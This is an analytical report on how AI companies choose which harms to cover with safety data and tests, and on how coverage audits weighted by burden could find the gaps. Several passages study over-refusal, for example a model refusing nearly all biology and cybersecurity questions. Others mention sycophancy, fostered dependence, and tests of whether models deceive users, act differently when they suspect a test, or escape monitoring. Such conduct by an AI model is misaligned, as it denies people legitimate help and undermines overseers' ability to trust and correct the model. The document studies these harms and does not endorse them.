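Anthropic has adopted this approach in the constitution it uses to train Claude. The earlier version was a list of standalone principles. In *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Axios contrasts that version's explicit guardrails with the new one's emphasis on situational judgement. Anthropic says it wants models to "apply broad principles rather than mechanically following specific rules" in new situations, though it accepts that rules can make a model more predictable. OpenAI has also moved away from training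 based on refusal alone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained o3 to refuse harmful requests but trained GPT-5 Thinking with a method that focuses on whether the answer is safe.

In May 2026, Anthropic reported that training Claude on documents about its constitution and on stories about AIs behaving admirably improved its behaviour on tests that looked nothing like the training material. Training on conversations in which Claude advised a user on an ethical problem had the same effect. Demonstrations of good behaviour alone were often not enough, and Anthropic's best methods also taught Claude to explain why some actions were better than others.

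*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for beneficial traits improved on tests of alignment, health and mental health that differed from its training. A model trained on the same conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of the main tests. The improvement therefore came from what the researchers rewarded, not just from the subjects of the conversations, and more frequent refusals did not explain it.

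These results give good reason not to treat every low count in a dataset as a danger to users, but they don't show that protection carries over to every harm. Researchers test carry-over by leaving out a harm they already know about. Protection may carry over less well to harms that nobody has listed, because some of them don't resemble the familiar ones. For example, a model that has learned to decline requests for weapons may have learned little about recognising when its warmth is making a user dependent on it.

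A model can also pass a few tests and still fail on many untested harms. Suppose that a company's model would fail seriously on 45% of the harms missing from its training data. If the company tests five of the missing harms at random, the chance that the model passes all five is $0.55^5$, or about 5%. Five passes are therefore only just enough to rule out a 45% failure rate at the usual 5% significance level. Real tests are less informative, because nobody can draw a random sample from harms they haven't thought of.

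Choosing principles by their results on familiar harms can also mislead a company. In the study by Del Pinal and colleagues, virtue principles produced the safest model overall after broad training, with harmful answers to 4.4% of requests. When the training data covered only harassment, consequence-based principles did best, with a harmful-answer rate of 18.5% against 22.0% for virtue principles. All the safety-trained models in the study used some set of principles, so the study can't show whether principles carry over better than plain examples.

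A new model can handle a familiar harm worse than earlier models did, without anyone intending it. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 generally did about as well as earlier models on prompts related to its usage policy and users' wellbeing, but did worse in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. The company largely fixed this in its own app by changing the instructions the model receives before each conversation. It could do so because its tests for suicide and self-harm showed the problem, and it would have had no such warning if the model had become worse at something it did not test.

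Yu and colleagues warn that concentrating on known risks can create "unwarranted confidence". But the lack of a test for a harm doesn't show that the model handles it badly, and the model may handle it perfectly well. To find out, a company has to look beyond its lists, for instance at real conversations. In the study that rewarded beneficial traits, 16 of the 53 tests were drawn from users' conversations in a way that protected privacy.

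### Needless refusals in heavily guarded subjects

Safeguards on a subject can also be so strict that a model refuses harmless requests about it. Some older datasets encourage this by treating refusal as the right answer in disputed categories. SORRY-Bench includes legal advice, for example, and Gemini 1.5 Flash was the only one of more than 50 models that consistently refused to give any. Whether that refusal is appropriate depends on what the developer wants. Xie and colleagues suggest that people who use the benchmark ignore categories they consider acceptable, but if they don't, the overall score will still reward refusals in those categories.

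In 2026, the problem seemed worst in biology and cybersecurity, two subjects that companies guard because experts consider them dangerous. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research prompts, and three models refused more than half of the requests written to be legitimate. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by Vals AI, an independent testing company.

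When Fable 5 won't answer a request, it sometimes passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In another independent set of tests, this happened in about 8% of tasks, mostly with science questions. Anthropic, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, said that more than 95% of sessions had no such handover, and its own tests found very few needless refusals in the areas its usage policy covers. All of these figures could be right, because a safeguard that hardly affects the average user can still make a model nearly useless to a biologist.

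Many refusals come from a classifier, a separate program that Anthropic and some other companies put in front of the model to judge whether a request is dangerous. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports classifier blocks and model refusals separately for Claude Opus 5 on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless requests that look suspicious. The classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests and the model refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the refusals. Anthropic had reported in July that Opus 5 had one of the lowest rates of needless refusal of any recent model, but the requests in OR-Bench-Hard are unusually difficult, and Anthropic's figure may not count classifier blocks in the same way. Training the model on more varied examples would help reduce its 6.2% but would not change a classifier trained on other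 data.

Refusal counts can also be wrong because some tests look for stock phrases at the start of an answer. By that method, GPT-5 mini refused 32.8% of a large mixed set of prompts, but a judge of the answers put the rate at 20.9%, because the model often began with an apology and then helped. Opus 5 refuses in a more conversational style, so the same method found a rate of 7.0%, compared with 11.5% when the answers were judged.

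Refusals can be even harder to recognise in conversations about mental health. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of how users and mental health professionals experience refusals, counts replies that steer the conversation to a different topic as refusals. By that definition, a chatbot that responds to every mention of sadness by referring the user to a crisis line may be refusing to talk, although it would probably pass a safety test.

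Safer models don't have to refuse more harmless instructions, however. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models on harmful and harmless instructions for a robot that assists patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and models that obeyed fewer harmful instructions did not refuse noticeably more harmless ones. Within a single developer's family of already safe models, though, the more cautious versions tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

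One remedy is to give harmless requests their own categories. Some of the 996 labels in the taxonomy in *Opir* (2026) cover safe material on sensitive subjects, such as defensive cybersecurity, general medical information and replies to hate speech. A model trained on such examples can learn that a nurse asking about overdoses may need an answer. Someone has to write these examples, though, and a company under pressure over a dangerous answer has less reason to pay for them than for more examples of what to refuse.

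## Which harms are left with too little safety data

Some subjects have such strict safeguards that biologists struggle to get ordinary questions answered, while others have hardly any safety data. Reporters prefer sudden events with victims they can name, many red-teaming datasets contain only single exchanges, and many of the people who write them live in the United States. The evidence so far suggests that harms are likely to get too little data if they build up slowly, hurt each victim only slightly, can't be traced to a single answer, or mostly affect people who live far from newsrooms and AI companies.

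Counting papers and test questions can show that a harm has little safety data, but judging whether it has too little also requires knowing how much damage the harm does. Researchers have barely measured the damage from some of the harms that develop most slowly.

### Lost skills and dependence on chatbots

*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examines how much attention AI developers and researchers pay to two slow harms, deskilling and addiction. Deskilling is the gradual loss of a skill by people who hand the task to an AI model. Addiction, as the paper uses the term, means repeatedly failing to control a behaviour and continuing it despite serious consequences.

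Deskilling and addiction got very little attention in the documents that OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI published about their main models between 2022 and 2025. This finding comes from a keyword search of the documents and a reading of the matching passages. The standard was generous, since a topic counted if a company discussed it, tested for it or said it intended to reduce it. Discrimination and hate speech appeared from the start, and weapons and cyberattacks got more attention in the last two years of the period.

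A search of titles and abstracts covered four years of papers from leading AI conferences. In 2025 these conferences published about 18,000 papers, including more than 2,000 on AI safety. Ten dealt with cognitive or mental health. Across all four years, the search found no papers on deskilling and two on addiction, one of them about software that suggests breaks to its users.

A keyword search misses papers that use other words. The published keywords for deskilling are "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so a paper about chatbots and critical thinking might not match. There were also too many conference papers for Chalkidis and Søgaard to check the results by hand. But even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, there would be about 100 in 2025, or at most 5% of the safety papers.

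Their review of company documents just missed a change at OpenAI. The last OpenAI document on their list is the August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's abilities, risks and tests. OpenAI announced its emotional reliance test that October, but it has announced nothing similar for deskilling.

Deskilling and emotional reliance both come from depending too much on a chatbot, but OpenAI tests only for emotional reliance. Emotional reliance had far more dramatic publicity, including lawsuits that accused Character.AI of making its chatbots addictive by design. It is also easier to test for, because an annotator can read a reply that discourages a lonely user from seeing friends and recognise it as bad. Comparing the two harms therefore can't separate the effect of publicity from the effect of being easy to test.

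One of Chalkidis and Søgaard's examples illustrates how hard it would be to train a model against deskilling. When they asked DeepSeek V3.2 for a recipe, it gave a long and complete answer. After they instructed it to protect the user's cognitive abilities, it asked questions that made the user think about what they wanted and perhaps look in the fridge. An annotator comparing the two answers would probably choose the recipe, because the user asked for one. Training on ordinary preference data would then reinforce the behavior that Chalkidis and Søgaard want to reduce. Any harm from such answers would build up over hundreds of them across several years.

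It is also unclear how serious deskilling is. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite a study in which doctors became worse at colonoscopies after continuous exposure to AI assistance. In a trial with almost 1,000 consultants, those with AI help did better at data science tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills involved. But most studies of deskilling and addiction are surveys in which people describe themselves at a single point in time, so they can't show that AI caused the problem. Some lost skills also matter little, such as the arithmetic that adults now do with calculators. Neither of the two main diagnostic manuals yet lists AI addiction as a diagnosis.

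### Five explanations for the neglect

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why developers and researchers concentrate on other harms, but acknowledge that the list is based heavily on their own perception.

- Companies have to obey the law, which covers discrimination and illegal content but, outside China, does not directly address deskilling or AI addiction.
- Companies want customers to trust their products and feel comfortable with them. Persuading people to use a product less brings in no money.
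- Some harms are tangible. Anyone can see that an image is violent, but a weakening memory is hard to notice early.
- Researchers and companies favour problems on which they expect quick progress.
- University researchers tend to follow the industry's choice of subjects, because companies have more money, computing power and staff.

Chalkidis and Søgaard write that deskilling and addiction had already received considerable attention from the media and academics. In Pew's survey, the erosion of human abilities and connections was the most common reason Americans gave for rating AI's risks as high. If general public concern determined what companies test, deskilling should be among their top priorities.

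If publicity works mainly by threatening a company's reputation, that would help explain why concern about workers losing skills had so little effect. Public concern probably doesn't put much pressure on a company unless people can trace the harm to it. A worker who can no longer write a report unaided may have used three companies' chatbots over several years, so no reporter can blame any one of them.

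New rules in China may help show how much the law matters. According to Chalkidis and Søgaard, the rules cover AI services that behave like people and include mental health assessments, time limits and reminders that the user is talking to a machine. If Chinese developers begin testing for dependence and developers elsewhere do not, despite similar publicity, the law will be the most likely reason.

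### What companies study after a model is released

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also counts research papers, to find out whether companies study what happens when people use their products. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five large AI companies or six American universities. The study splits credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this method, the companies wrote 1,527 of the 9,439 papers and the universities 3,578. A keyword search and then a language model picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability.

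The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on work done before release, such as testing a model or training it to behave as intended. University researchers did most of the influential work on bias. Strauss and colleagues also searched for papers on eight areas they considered high-risk after release, which made up 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'. The table below gives rates for six of these areas, calculated from the study's counts.

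| Area | University papers per 1,000 | Company papers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Inaccurate answers | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on behaviour | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising and hiring | 4 | 3 |

The companies wrote about inaccurate answers twice as often as the universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. This fits the idea that companies put their customers' problems first, because inaccurate answers annoy paying customers while misinformation mostly harms people who never used the model. But only eight company papers concerned misinformation, so a few more would have changed this comparison. None of the papers on influencing behaviour covered addiction or relationships with chatbots.

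The 4% figure exaggerates the neglect because it is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety. Strauss and colleagues also report the proportion of papers in each area that concern safety. Based on those proportions, the eight areas make up about 114 of 693 safety papers (after dividing up shared papers), or roughly a sixth. The study also leaves out system cards and anything companies did not publish. It ends in March 2025, the month before the update that made ChatGPT sycophantic.

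Outsiders can't easily fill the gaps that companies leave in safety data. A harm that develops slowly may be visible only across months of one person's conversations, and Strauss and colleagues point out that companies keep such records to themselves, partly because the records could reveal bias, privacy leaks or manipulation.

Experts may also be studying a harm without the people who build safety tests hearing about it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,775 papers from two AI ethics conferences with 1,780 from AI safety researchers. Work on labour conditions and the environment featured much more prominently in the ethics papers, while only the safety papers used words for catastrophic risks. A language model judged that 95.4% of the papers engaged little or not at all with the other field. That may be normal, since most papers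 on any subject ignore neighbouring fields, but a company could still hire well-read safety researchers who have seen little of the work on data workers or emotional over-reliance.

### News coverage and testing compared

Harms that get more news coverage do not necessarily get more testing. Economic harm appeared in 25.3% of the articles on negative effects of AI that Allaham and colleagues analysed, while content safety appeared in 8.3%. Yet developers and outside testers cover violent, hateful and sexual content more consistently than other social harms, and there are hardly any tests for whether a model causes people to lose their jobs.

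Job losses are hard to represent as a prompt and a harmful response. For example, if a chatbot writes 500 product descriptions for a shop and the shop then lets its copywriter go, no annotator would label the descriptions harmful, even though their quality may have contributed to the job loss. The "economic harm" category in datasets such as HEx-PHI doesn't cover job losses, because it comes from a usage policy about activities such as gambling and payday lending.

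Other harms also get less safety work than their news coverage would suggest. Privacy appeared in 13.6% of the articles, more than content safety, but developers' release reports averaged 0.28 out of 3 for it, compared with 0.91 for sensitive content. Deception and manipulation, especially in politics, appeared in 18.5% of the articles, but political campaigning and fraud together made up 4.2% of the prompts in the training data that Kumar and colleagues examined.

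Two things could hide a real effect of news coverage. Successful testing may lead to fewer stories, because a chatbot that rarely produces violent material gives reporters little to write about. The tests may also reflect older news. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that toxic language attracted interest early and that researchers have since put major effort into datasets and methods for detecting it. As Downs would expect, a company that tests for hate speech today may be using tools that exist because of a social media scandal ten years ago.

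Public benchmarks also cover harms unevenly. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) analysed 194,955 benchmark questions and found that most concerned made-up facts, bias and unreliability. Of the questions on bias, 96.4% came from one benchmark, BBQ, which asks about social stereotypes. A harm can therefore have thousands of questions and still be poorly covered if they all approach it in the same way. Yu and colleagues write that most benchmarks use prompts optimised for ease of measurement, which may partly explain the uneven coverage.

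### Health advice, biological weapons and loss of control

The prediction fails for some harms. Bad medical advice affects many people slightly and is hard to trace, and the older public datasets do neglect it. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a report on an October update, has separate sections on general health conversations and mental health. It also reports how the models perform in cases that users flagged, so some complaints now lead directly to tests. Health advice is easier to test than deskilling because a doctor can read one answer and judge whether it is wrong. A harm that is spread across many people can apparently get good coverage if an expert can recognise it in a single answer and many customers care about it.

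Biological weapons get far more testing than the number of known incidents would justify, and the severity of the harm explains this much better than news coverage does. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of tests for the "High" and "Critical" levels of biological capability. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), about a model for life science research, lists eight biological and chemical tests, including one on troubleshooting virology experiments and one on whether coronaviruses can enter cells. A model made for biologists needs more such tests than most, but the general models also get several.

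Companies can make a harm easier to test if they try hard enough. One example is loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction. *Bench-2-CoP* found almost no questions about it in public benchmarks, and argued that benchmarks built around well-defined tasks can't measure what a model might do on its own. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devoted about 50 pages to related problems, including whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or behaves better when it suspects a test, and whether people can detect misbehaviour by monitoring it. Its section on health takes up about two pages. Page counts are a crude measure, since new methods need more explanation than familiar ones, but the difference is large.

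Slow harms are hard to test, but that may not be the only reason companies neglect them. Nobody had a simple way to test for loss of control either, but companies and outside institutes spent years developing methods. To study a slow harm, companies could presumably follow volunteers for six months and measure how their writing changes with and without a chatbot. Such a study would be slower and more expensive than a benchmark, but it wouldn't need any new scientific ideas.

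The law now reinforces some of these priorities. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), companies that follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must look for serious risks specific to their own models. They must also always assess the four dangers that OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers, such as cyberattacks and loss of control. The code is voluntary, but companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the relevant parts of the AI Act.

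According to *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), negotiators disagreed over whether the code should concentrate on extreme dangers or treat other risks as equally important. The final code mentions risks to fundamental rights, but its four compulsory subjects include almost nothing about them. Outside testers have begun to follow the same four subjects. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a system for collecting test results under the code, and the system's harmful test requests cover those subjects.

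Public attention is neither necessary nor sufficient for testing. Companies test heavily for biological weapons despite few incidents, and they do little about job losses despite thousands of articles. Attention better explains when a company starts testing for a harm it already has some way to test. For instance, OpenAI could have tested for emotional reliance in 2023 but did so only after a year of stories about troubled users. Severity and law better explain why companies focus on weapons and cyberattacks, while ease of testing and commercial interest better explain why there is so little data on deskilling.

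### Reasons to accept unequal coverage

Companies may be right to spend more on rare catastrophes than incident counts alone would justify. Suppose AI creates a 1 in 200 chance each year of an epidemic that kills a million people. That averages 5,000 deaths a year, but the probability of seeing no such epidemic in ten years is $0.995^{10}$, or about 95%. Ten years without one would therefore be very weak evidence of safety. But nobody knows whether the chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 20,000, and at 1 in 20,000 the average falls to 50 deaths a year. The case for heavy testing depends on expert judgement that researchers can't check against incident data, whereas they could in principle count the victims of a common harm.

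Even among common harms, the number of tests shouldn't simply follow the number of bad answers. Yu and colleagues suggest estimating how often users encounter a harmful answer as follows:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

According to the paper, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of harmful requests about self-harm. These requests made up 0.05% of a collection of real conversations, so the model would answer one in about 1 in 90,000 conversations. It refused 84.8% of requests for sexual content, which made up 5.93% of the collection, so it would answer one in about 1 in 110. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, but this is the result of multiplying the paper's own numbers.) Harmful sexual answers would be about 800 times as common, but one bad answer about self-harm can contribute to a death,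 so a company could reasonably write more tests for self-harm.

Severity can justify uneven coverage only if people have weighed it, and the makers of public benchmarks seldom do. Yu and colleagues found that 36 of 210 benchmarks distinguish between more and less severe harm, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for the distinction. Severity may justify the uneven coverage in OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risks, but hardly in most public benchmarks.

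Some gaps are also acceptable because safety data can't fix every harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and AI. Harm occurred most often alongside misuse, poor governance or use in an unsuitable setting, rather than a model defect. It often affected children who had never used the system. A school that gives an adult product to eight-year-olds needs a different product or a different rule, and better refusals would help only a little. People who lose jobs to AI need retraining or unemployment benefits, and heavy users may need time limits, as Chalkidis and Søgaard propose.

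Many harmful AI systems are not chatbots. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) compared a collection of AI incidents with a well-known list of security weaknesses in software that uses language models. More than a third of the labelled incidents, 2,394 in all, did not fit any weakness on the list. Writing more prompts for chatbots would not have prevented any of these incidents, which included facial recognition that misidentified people and hiring tools that discriminated.

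Companies could use this argument too freely, however. A company still needs to measure a harm that requires a change of policy, because choosing a policy depends on knowing how common the harm is. Testers can also examine a whole product, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did when it checked whether ChatGPT's alerts reached parents. The boundary between a model's faults and a product's is often unclear. Kong (2026), in *Child Safety in Generative AI*, notes that researchers often derive their harm categories from regulations or theory, and that critics think such categories can miss failures in real use. A company that relies on these categories may conclude that a problem lies outside the model simply because no category describes it.

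### Where each harm drops out

The table below shows at what point each harm most likely drops out of the finished data and how strong the evidence is that its coverage is poor.

| Harm | Where it most likely drops out | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skills | Low priority; annotators can't recognise a bad answer | Moderate: very few papers and no known standard test, but the damage is uncertain |
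| Emotional reliance | No category in OpenAI's standard tests until late 2025 | Strong for the earlier gap, which OpenAI has since narrowed |
| Job losses | Nobody can write a bad answer | Strong that prompts can't capture them; more safety data would help little |
| Environmental damage and labellers' working conditions | Low priority, or companies keep the results private | Moderate: published reports contain little, but private records may exist |
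| Bad medical advice | No category in several public datasets | Mixed: OpenAI now tests health advice separately |
| Discrimination that victims can't see, as in hiring | Nobody notices | Weak: unseen cases are missing from incident records too |
| Misinformation that harms non-users | Low priority | Weak to moderate: few company papers, all from before April 2025 |
| Harms in languages other than English | Nobody writes examples | Strong for the missing data, weaker for the resulting harm |
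| Harms to children from how people use a product | No category, because tests stop at the model's answer | Moderate: many incidents, but only those that became public |
| Loss of control | Fixed questions can't capture it | Strong for public benchmarks in 2025; OpenAI now tests for it extensively |

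## How a coverage audit works and what it can correct

A company can write thousands of tests a year without knowing whether it chose the right harms. In a coverage audit, an auditor compares the harms in the company's safety data with the harms its models cause or could cause. The auditor lists categories of harm, sorts the data into them, estimates how much damage each category does, compares that with the amount of data in each category, and publishes the gaps. Existing methods are enough to do this, but the auditor has to make judgements that can change the result.

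### Sorting the data

The auditor should settle the list of harm categories before counting anything, because they may otherwise fit the categories to the data that already exist. The list also needs an "other" category for safety data and reported harms that fit nowhere else. If "other" holds 2% of the data but 20% of user complaints, the list is incomplete, and the auditor should read those complaints and create new categories from them.

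Datasets from different teams rarely use the same labels. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of public datasets, found at least ten incompatible labelling schemes, ranging from a yes-or-no label for offensiveness to a hierarchy of twelve hazards. The auditors mapped these schemes to six categories and called the mapping "a documented judgment, not a measurement". They wrote a working definition of each category, kept the original labels word for word and recorded the reason for every decision, so a critic can dispute one decision without redoing the audit. They also noted which languages each dataset covered, whether its harms were global or local, and whether others could obtain it.

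A category with many prompts can still have gaps. Yu and colleagues cite a study in which prompts labeled "violent wrongdoing" fell into different groups, such as planning an attack and playing a role in a story. If an auditor counted only labels, a company with 1,000 role-playing prompts and no planning prompts would seem well prepared for violence. Counting 20 versions of one request as 20 entries causes a similar problem, because a company could quickly appear to fill a gap by using a paraphrasing program.

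### Estimating the burden

The burden of a harm category is an estimate of how much damage it does:

$$\text{burden} = \text{exposure} \times \text{probability of harm} \times \text{severity}$$

Exposure is the number of people who encounter the problem in a given period, such as a year. The probability of harm is the share of those people it hurts, and severity is a weight for how badly it hurts them.

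A company's own usage data are usually the best source for exposure. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, and about one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. These figures mostly describe what could happen, because the researchers saw single conversations and usually couldn't tell what the user did next. To estimate the probability of harm, an auditor would need another source, such as a survey of similar users some months later.

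The study also shows why an auditor shouldn't rely on complaints. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that looked for problems only among badly rated answers would tend to miss these conversations.

Surveys can reach people who never complained. Members of affected groups may recognise harms that outsiders overlook. Experts have to supply the estimates for catastrophes that haven't happened. Incident reports describe real cases, but they inherit the biases of news coverage. Kong combines incident records with expert guidance to evaluate child safety. It seems best to publish the estimate from each source separately, because an average would hide any disagreement between them.

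An audit can easily repeat the news's priorities if all its sources depend on the news. Comparing sources helps only if they are independent. Suppose clinic records list 40 people harmed by a chatbot's medical advice, a survey finds 30, and six people are on both lists. Epidemiologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the total from this overlap. The survey found six of the clinics' 40 cases, or 15%, so its 30 cases are probably about 15% of the total, which would be 200. But if both lists mostly contain people who came forward after the same news story, 24 people might be on both, and the estimate would fall to 50. Close agreement between two sources can therefore mean that both have missed the same people.

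### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. They describe a chatbot company with three harm categories.

| Harm category | Share of safety data | People exposed | Probability of harm | Severity | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers to people in crisis | 60% | 100,000 | 1% | 5 | 5,000 |
| Help with fraud | 35% | 1,000,000 | 0.2% | 2 | 4,000 |
| Wrong everyday health advice | 5% | 2,000,000 | 1% | 0.5 | 10,000 |

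The total burden is 19,000, of which health advice accounts for 52.6%, bad answers to people in crisis for 26.3% and fraud for 21.1%. The coverage ratio compares these shares with the shares of safety data:

$$\text{coverage ratio} = \frac{\text{share of safety data}}{\text{share of burden}}$$

The ratio of a category's share of the data to its share of the burden is 2.28 for people in crisis, 1.66 for fraud and 0.095 for health advice. Health advice therefore has less than a tenth of the data it would have if the company divided its data in proportion to burden.

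Someone could object that most wrong health advice is trivial, such as a poor remedy for a cold. Cutting its severity from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces its burden to 1,000 and the total to 10,000. The ratios are then 1.2 for people in crisis, 0.875 for fraud and 0.5 for health advice. Health advice still has the lowest ratio, but a change in one value judgement has made the gap much smaller. To raise the ratio to 1, the severity would have to fall to about 0.024. One person harmed in a crisis would then count as much as more than 200 people given wrong health advice. Some people might accept that, but they could at least see what their choice of severity implied.

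An auditor can handle disputes about severity by publishing the ratios under several sets of weights. If a category has a low ratio under all of them, the company can't dismiss the gap as a matter of opinion. The weights should come from more than one group. Yu and colleagues describe a study in which women rated the same answers as more toxic than men did, and they argue that majority voting can erase the views of the people most exposed to a harm.

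The weights also have to be numbers that can be meaningfully multiplied. On many five-point scales, a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying by the score gives a meaningless burden estimate. Asking people how many cases of one harm would be as bad as one case of another avoids this problem, though the question is unpleasant and many people will struggle to answer it.

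### Weighting failure rates by how often people ask

Auditors can get part of the burden from existing benchmarks. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate on harmful requests by the share of real conversations that contain such requests, which is how sexual content came out as far more common than self-harm. An appendix to their review extends this calculation to expected damage:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{prevalence} \times \text{severity}$$

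Their example is copyright. It uses a platform with 1,000 daily users who each send ten messages a day, or about 3.65 million messages a year. They multiply that by four other figures:

- GPT-4 Turbo failed on about 0.6% of copyright requests that came with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards.
- About 1% of real messages contained a well-known jailbreak.
- Roughly 0.2% of copyright complaints led to a lawsuit, based on 3,944 lawsuits and about two million complaints a year.
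- A typical award in the United States was $31,591.

The result is very rough, at about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to $10,000. Awards within two standard deviations of the typical one, measured on a logarithmic scale, ran from $345 to $2.9 million, and substituting those amounts gives a range from about $150 to $1.3 million a year. The true average cost is probably above $14,000, because a few enormous awards raise the average well above the typical award. Yu and colleagues present the calculation as an illustration of how to reason from a benchmark score to damage, and the range is too wide for setting a budget.

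The example measures the company's legal costs, which could badly mislead a coverage audit. Most authors whose work a model copies will never sue, so this measure leaves out their losses. It would also put the burden of deskilling close to zero, because people who gradually lose a skill have nobody obvious to sue. An auditor who measured severity in lawsuits would end up recommending more tests for the harms that already get attention from lawyers and reporters. The severity weight needs to reflect what happens to people, whether or not it costs the company anything.

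Prevalence weighting also requires a failure rate, which hasn't been measured for an untested harm. The auditor would have to write perhaps 50 or 100 prompts for each empty category before estimating its burden. Otherwise, a category could stay empty because nobody had the test results needed to estimate its burden.

Some safety researchers doubt that this kind of arithmetic suits AI. Dobbe, whose objection Yu and colleagues discuss, argues that failures arise from complicated interactions between people, institutions and software, not from parts that break at a predictable rate. Yu and colleagues reply that the same is true of nuclear power and aviation, where engineers still use rough probabilities to compare dangers and then add safety margins. That seems a good defence of using burden to rank harms whose estimates differ by a factor of 100, but a weak one when the estimates differ by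 a factor of two.

### Why equal ratios are not the goal

After an audit, a company would usually be mistaken to move data around until every coverage ratio was 1, because the ratio doesn't measure how much good an additional example would do.

Suppose that in the invented company, 100 more examples would reduce the burden of bad answers to people in crisis by 0.1%, preventing 5 units of harm. The same number would reduce the burden of fraud by 1%, preventing 40 units, or that of health advice by 0.2%, preventing 20. The next 100 examples should therefore go to fraud, although its ratio is already 1.66. Health advice has the largest burden, but its errors may come from gaps in the model's medical knowledge, which examples of good answers do little to fill.

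In general, let $b_i$ be the burden that category $i$ would have with no safety data, and $f_i(n_i)$ the share of it that $n_i$ examples prevent. If the benefit of additional examples shrinks as their number grows, the best division of a fixed number of examples satisfies

$$b_1 f_1'(n_1) = b_2 f_2'(n_2) = b_3 f_3'(n_3)$$

Each term is the marginal benefit of a category, meaning the harm that one more example in it would prevent. If one term is larger than another, the company can prevent more harm by moving examples to the category with the larger term, and it should do so until the terms are equal. If examples differ in cost, for instance because only some need a doctor, the company has to divide each term by the cost of an example in that category before comparing them.

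Equal ratios would be right in the special case where every doubling of the examples prevented the same percentage of the burden in every category. The marginal benefit would then be proportional to $b_i / n_i$, so the best division would give each category data in proportion to its burden. The coverage ratio is therefore a reasonable first guess when nobody knows how well the data work. A very low ratio is a reason to investigate a category before spending money on it.

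The formula uses the burden that would exist without safety data because measuring against the remaining burden can make effective training look wasteful. If training has nearly stopped a model from giving instructions for suicide, the remaining burden is small, so a coverage ratio based on it would be high. A company that cut the data for this reason might bring the harm back. An auditor can roughly estimate the original burden by testing a version of the model from before its safety training.

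Marginal benefits are harder to measure than ratios, but a company can estimate them with a pilot. It could train several copies of a small model, each with 100 more examples from a different category, and test every copy on all the categories. This would also measure how much protection carries over from one category to another. The results might not hold for a much larger model, so the company would need to recheck the most important ones on that model.

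### Medical research funding and disease

Researchers have done something like a coverage audit of medical research for more than 25 years. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of such research, has to divide its budget among diseases. The audits mostly measure each disease's burden in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), which add the years people lose by dying early to the years they spend ill, weighting the years of illness by how disabling it is.

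In 1999, Gross, Anderson and Powe compared the NIH's 1996 spending on 29 conditions with several measures of disease burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) summarises their results and repeats the comparison for 2006. In 1996, a disease's funding had no relationship with the number of people who had it and a weak one with the number of deaths. Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) were the best predictor, but explained only 39% of the variation in funding. In 1998 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, recommended giving burden more consideration, but in 2006 DALYs explained less of the variation, 33%.

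The table shows coverage ratios for four of the 29 conditions, calculated from the 2006 study's figures.

| Condition | Share of funding | Share of DALYs | Coverage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 24.4% | 2.1% | 11.5 |
| Breast cancer | 6.0% | 2.5% | 2.4 |
| Depression | 2.8% | 16.6% | 0.17 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 0.6% | 6.0% | 0.09 |

The NIH spent about $5,000 on AIDS for each disability-adjusted life year (DALY) lost to it in North America, and about $41 per DALY on chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

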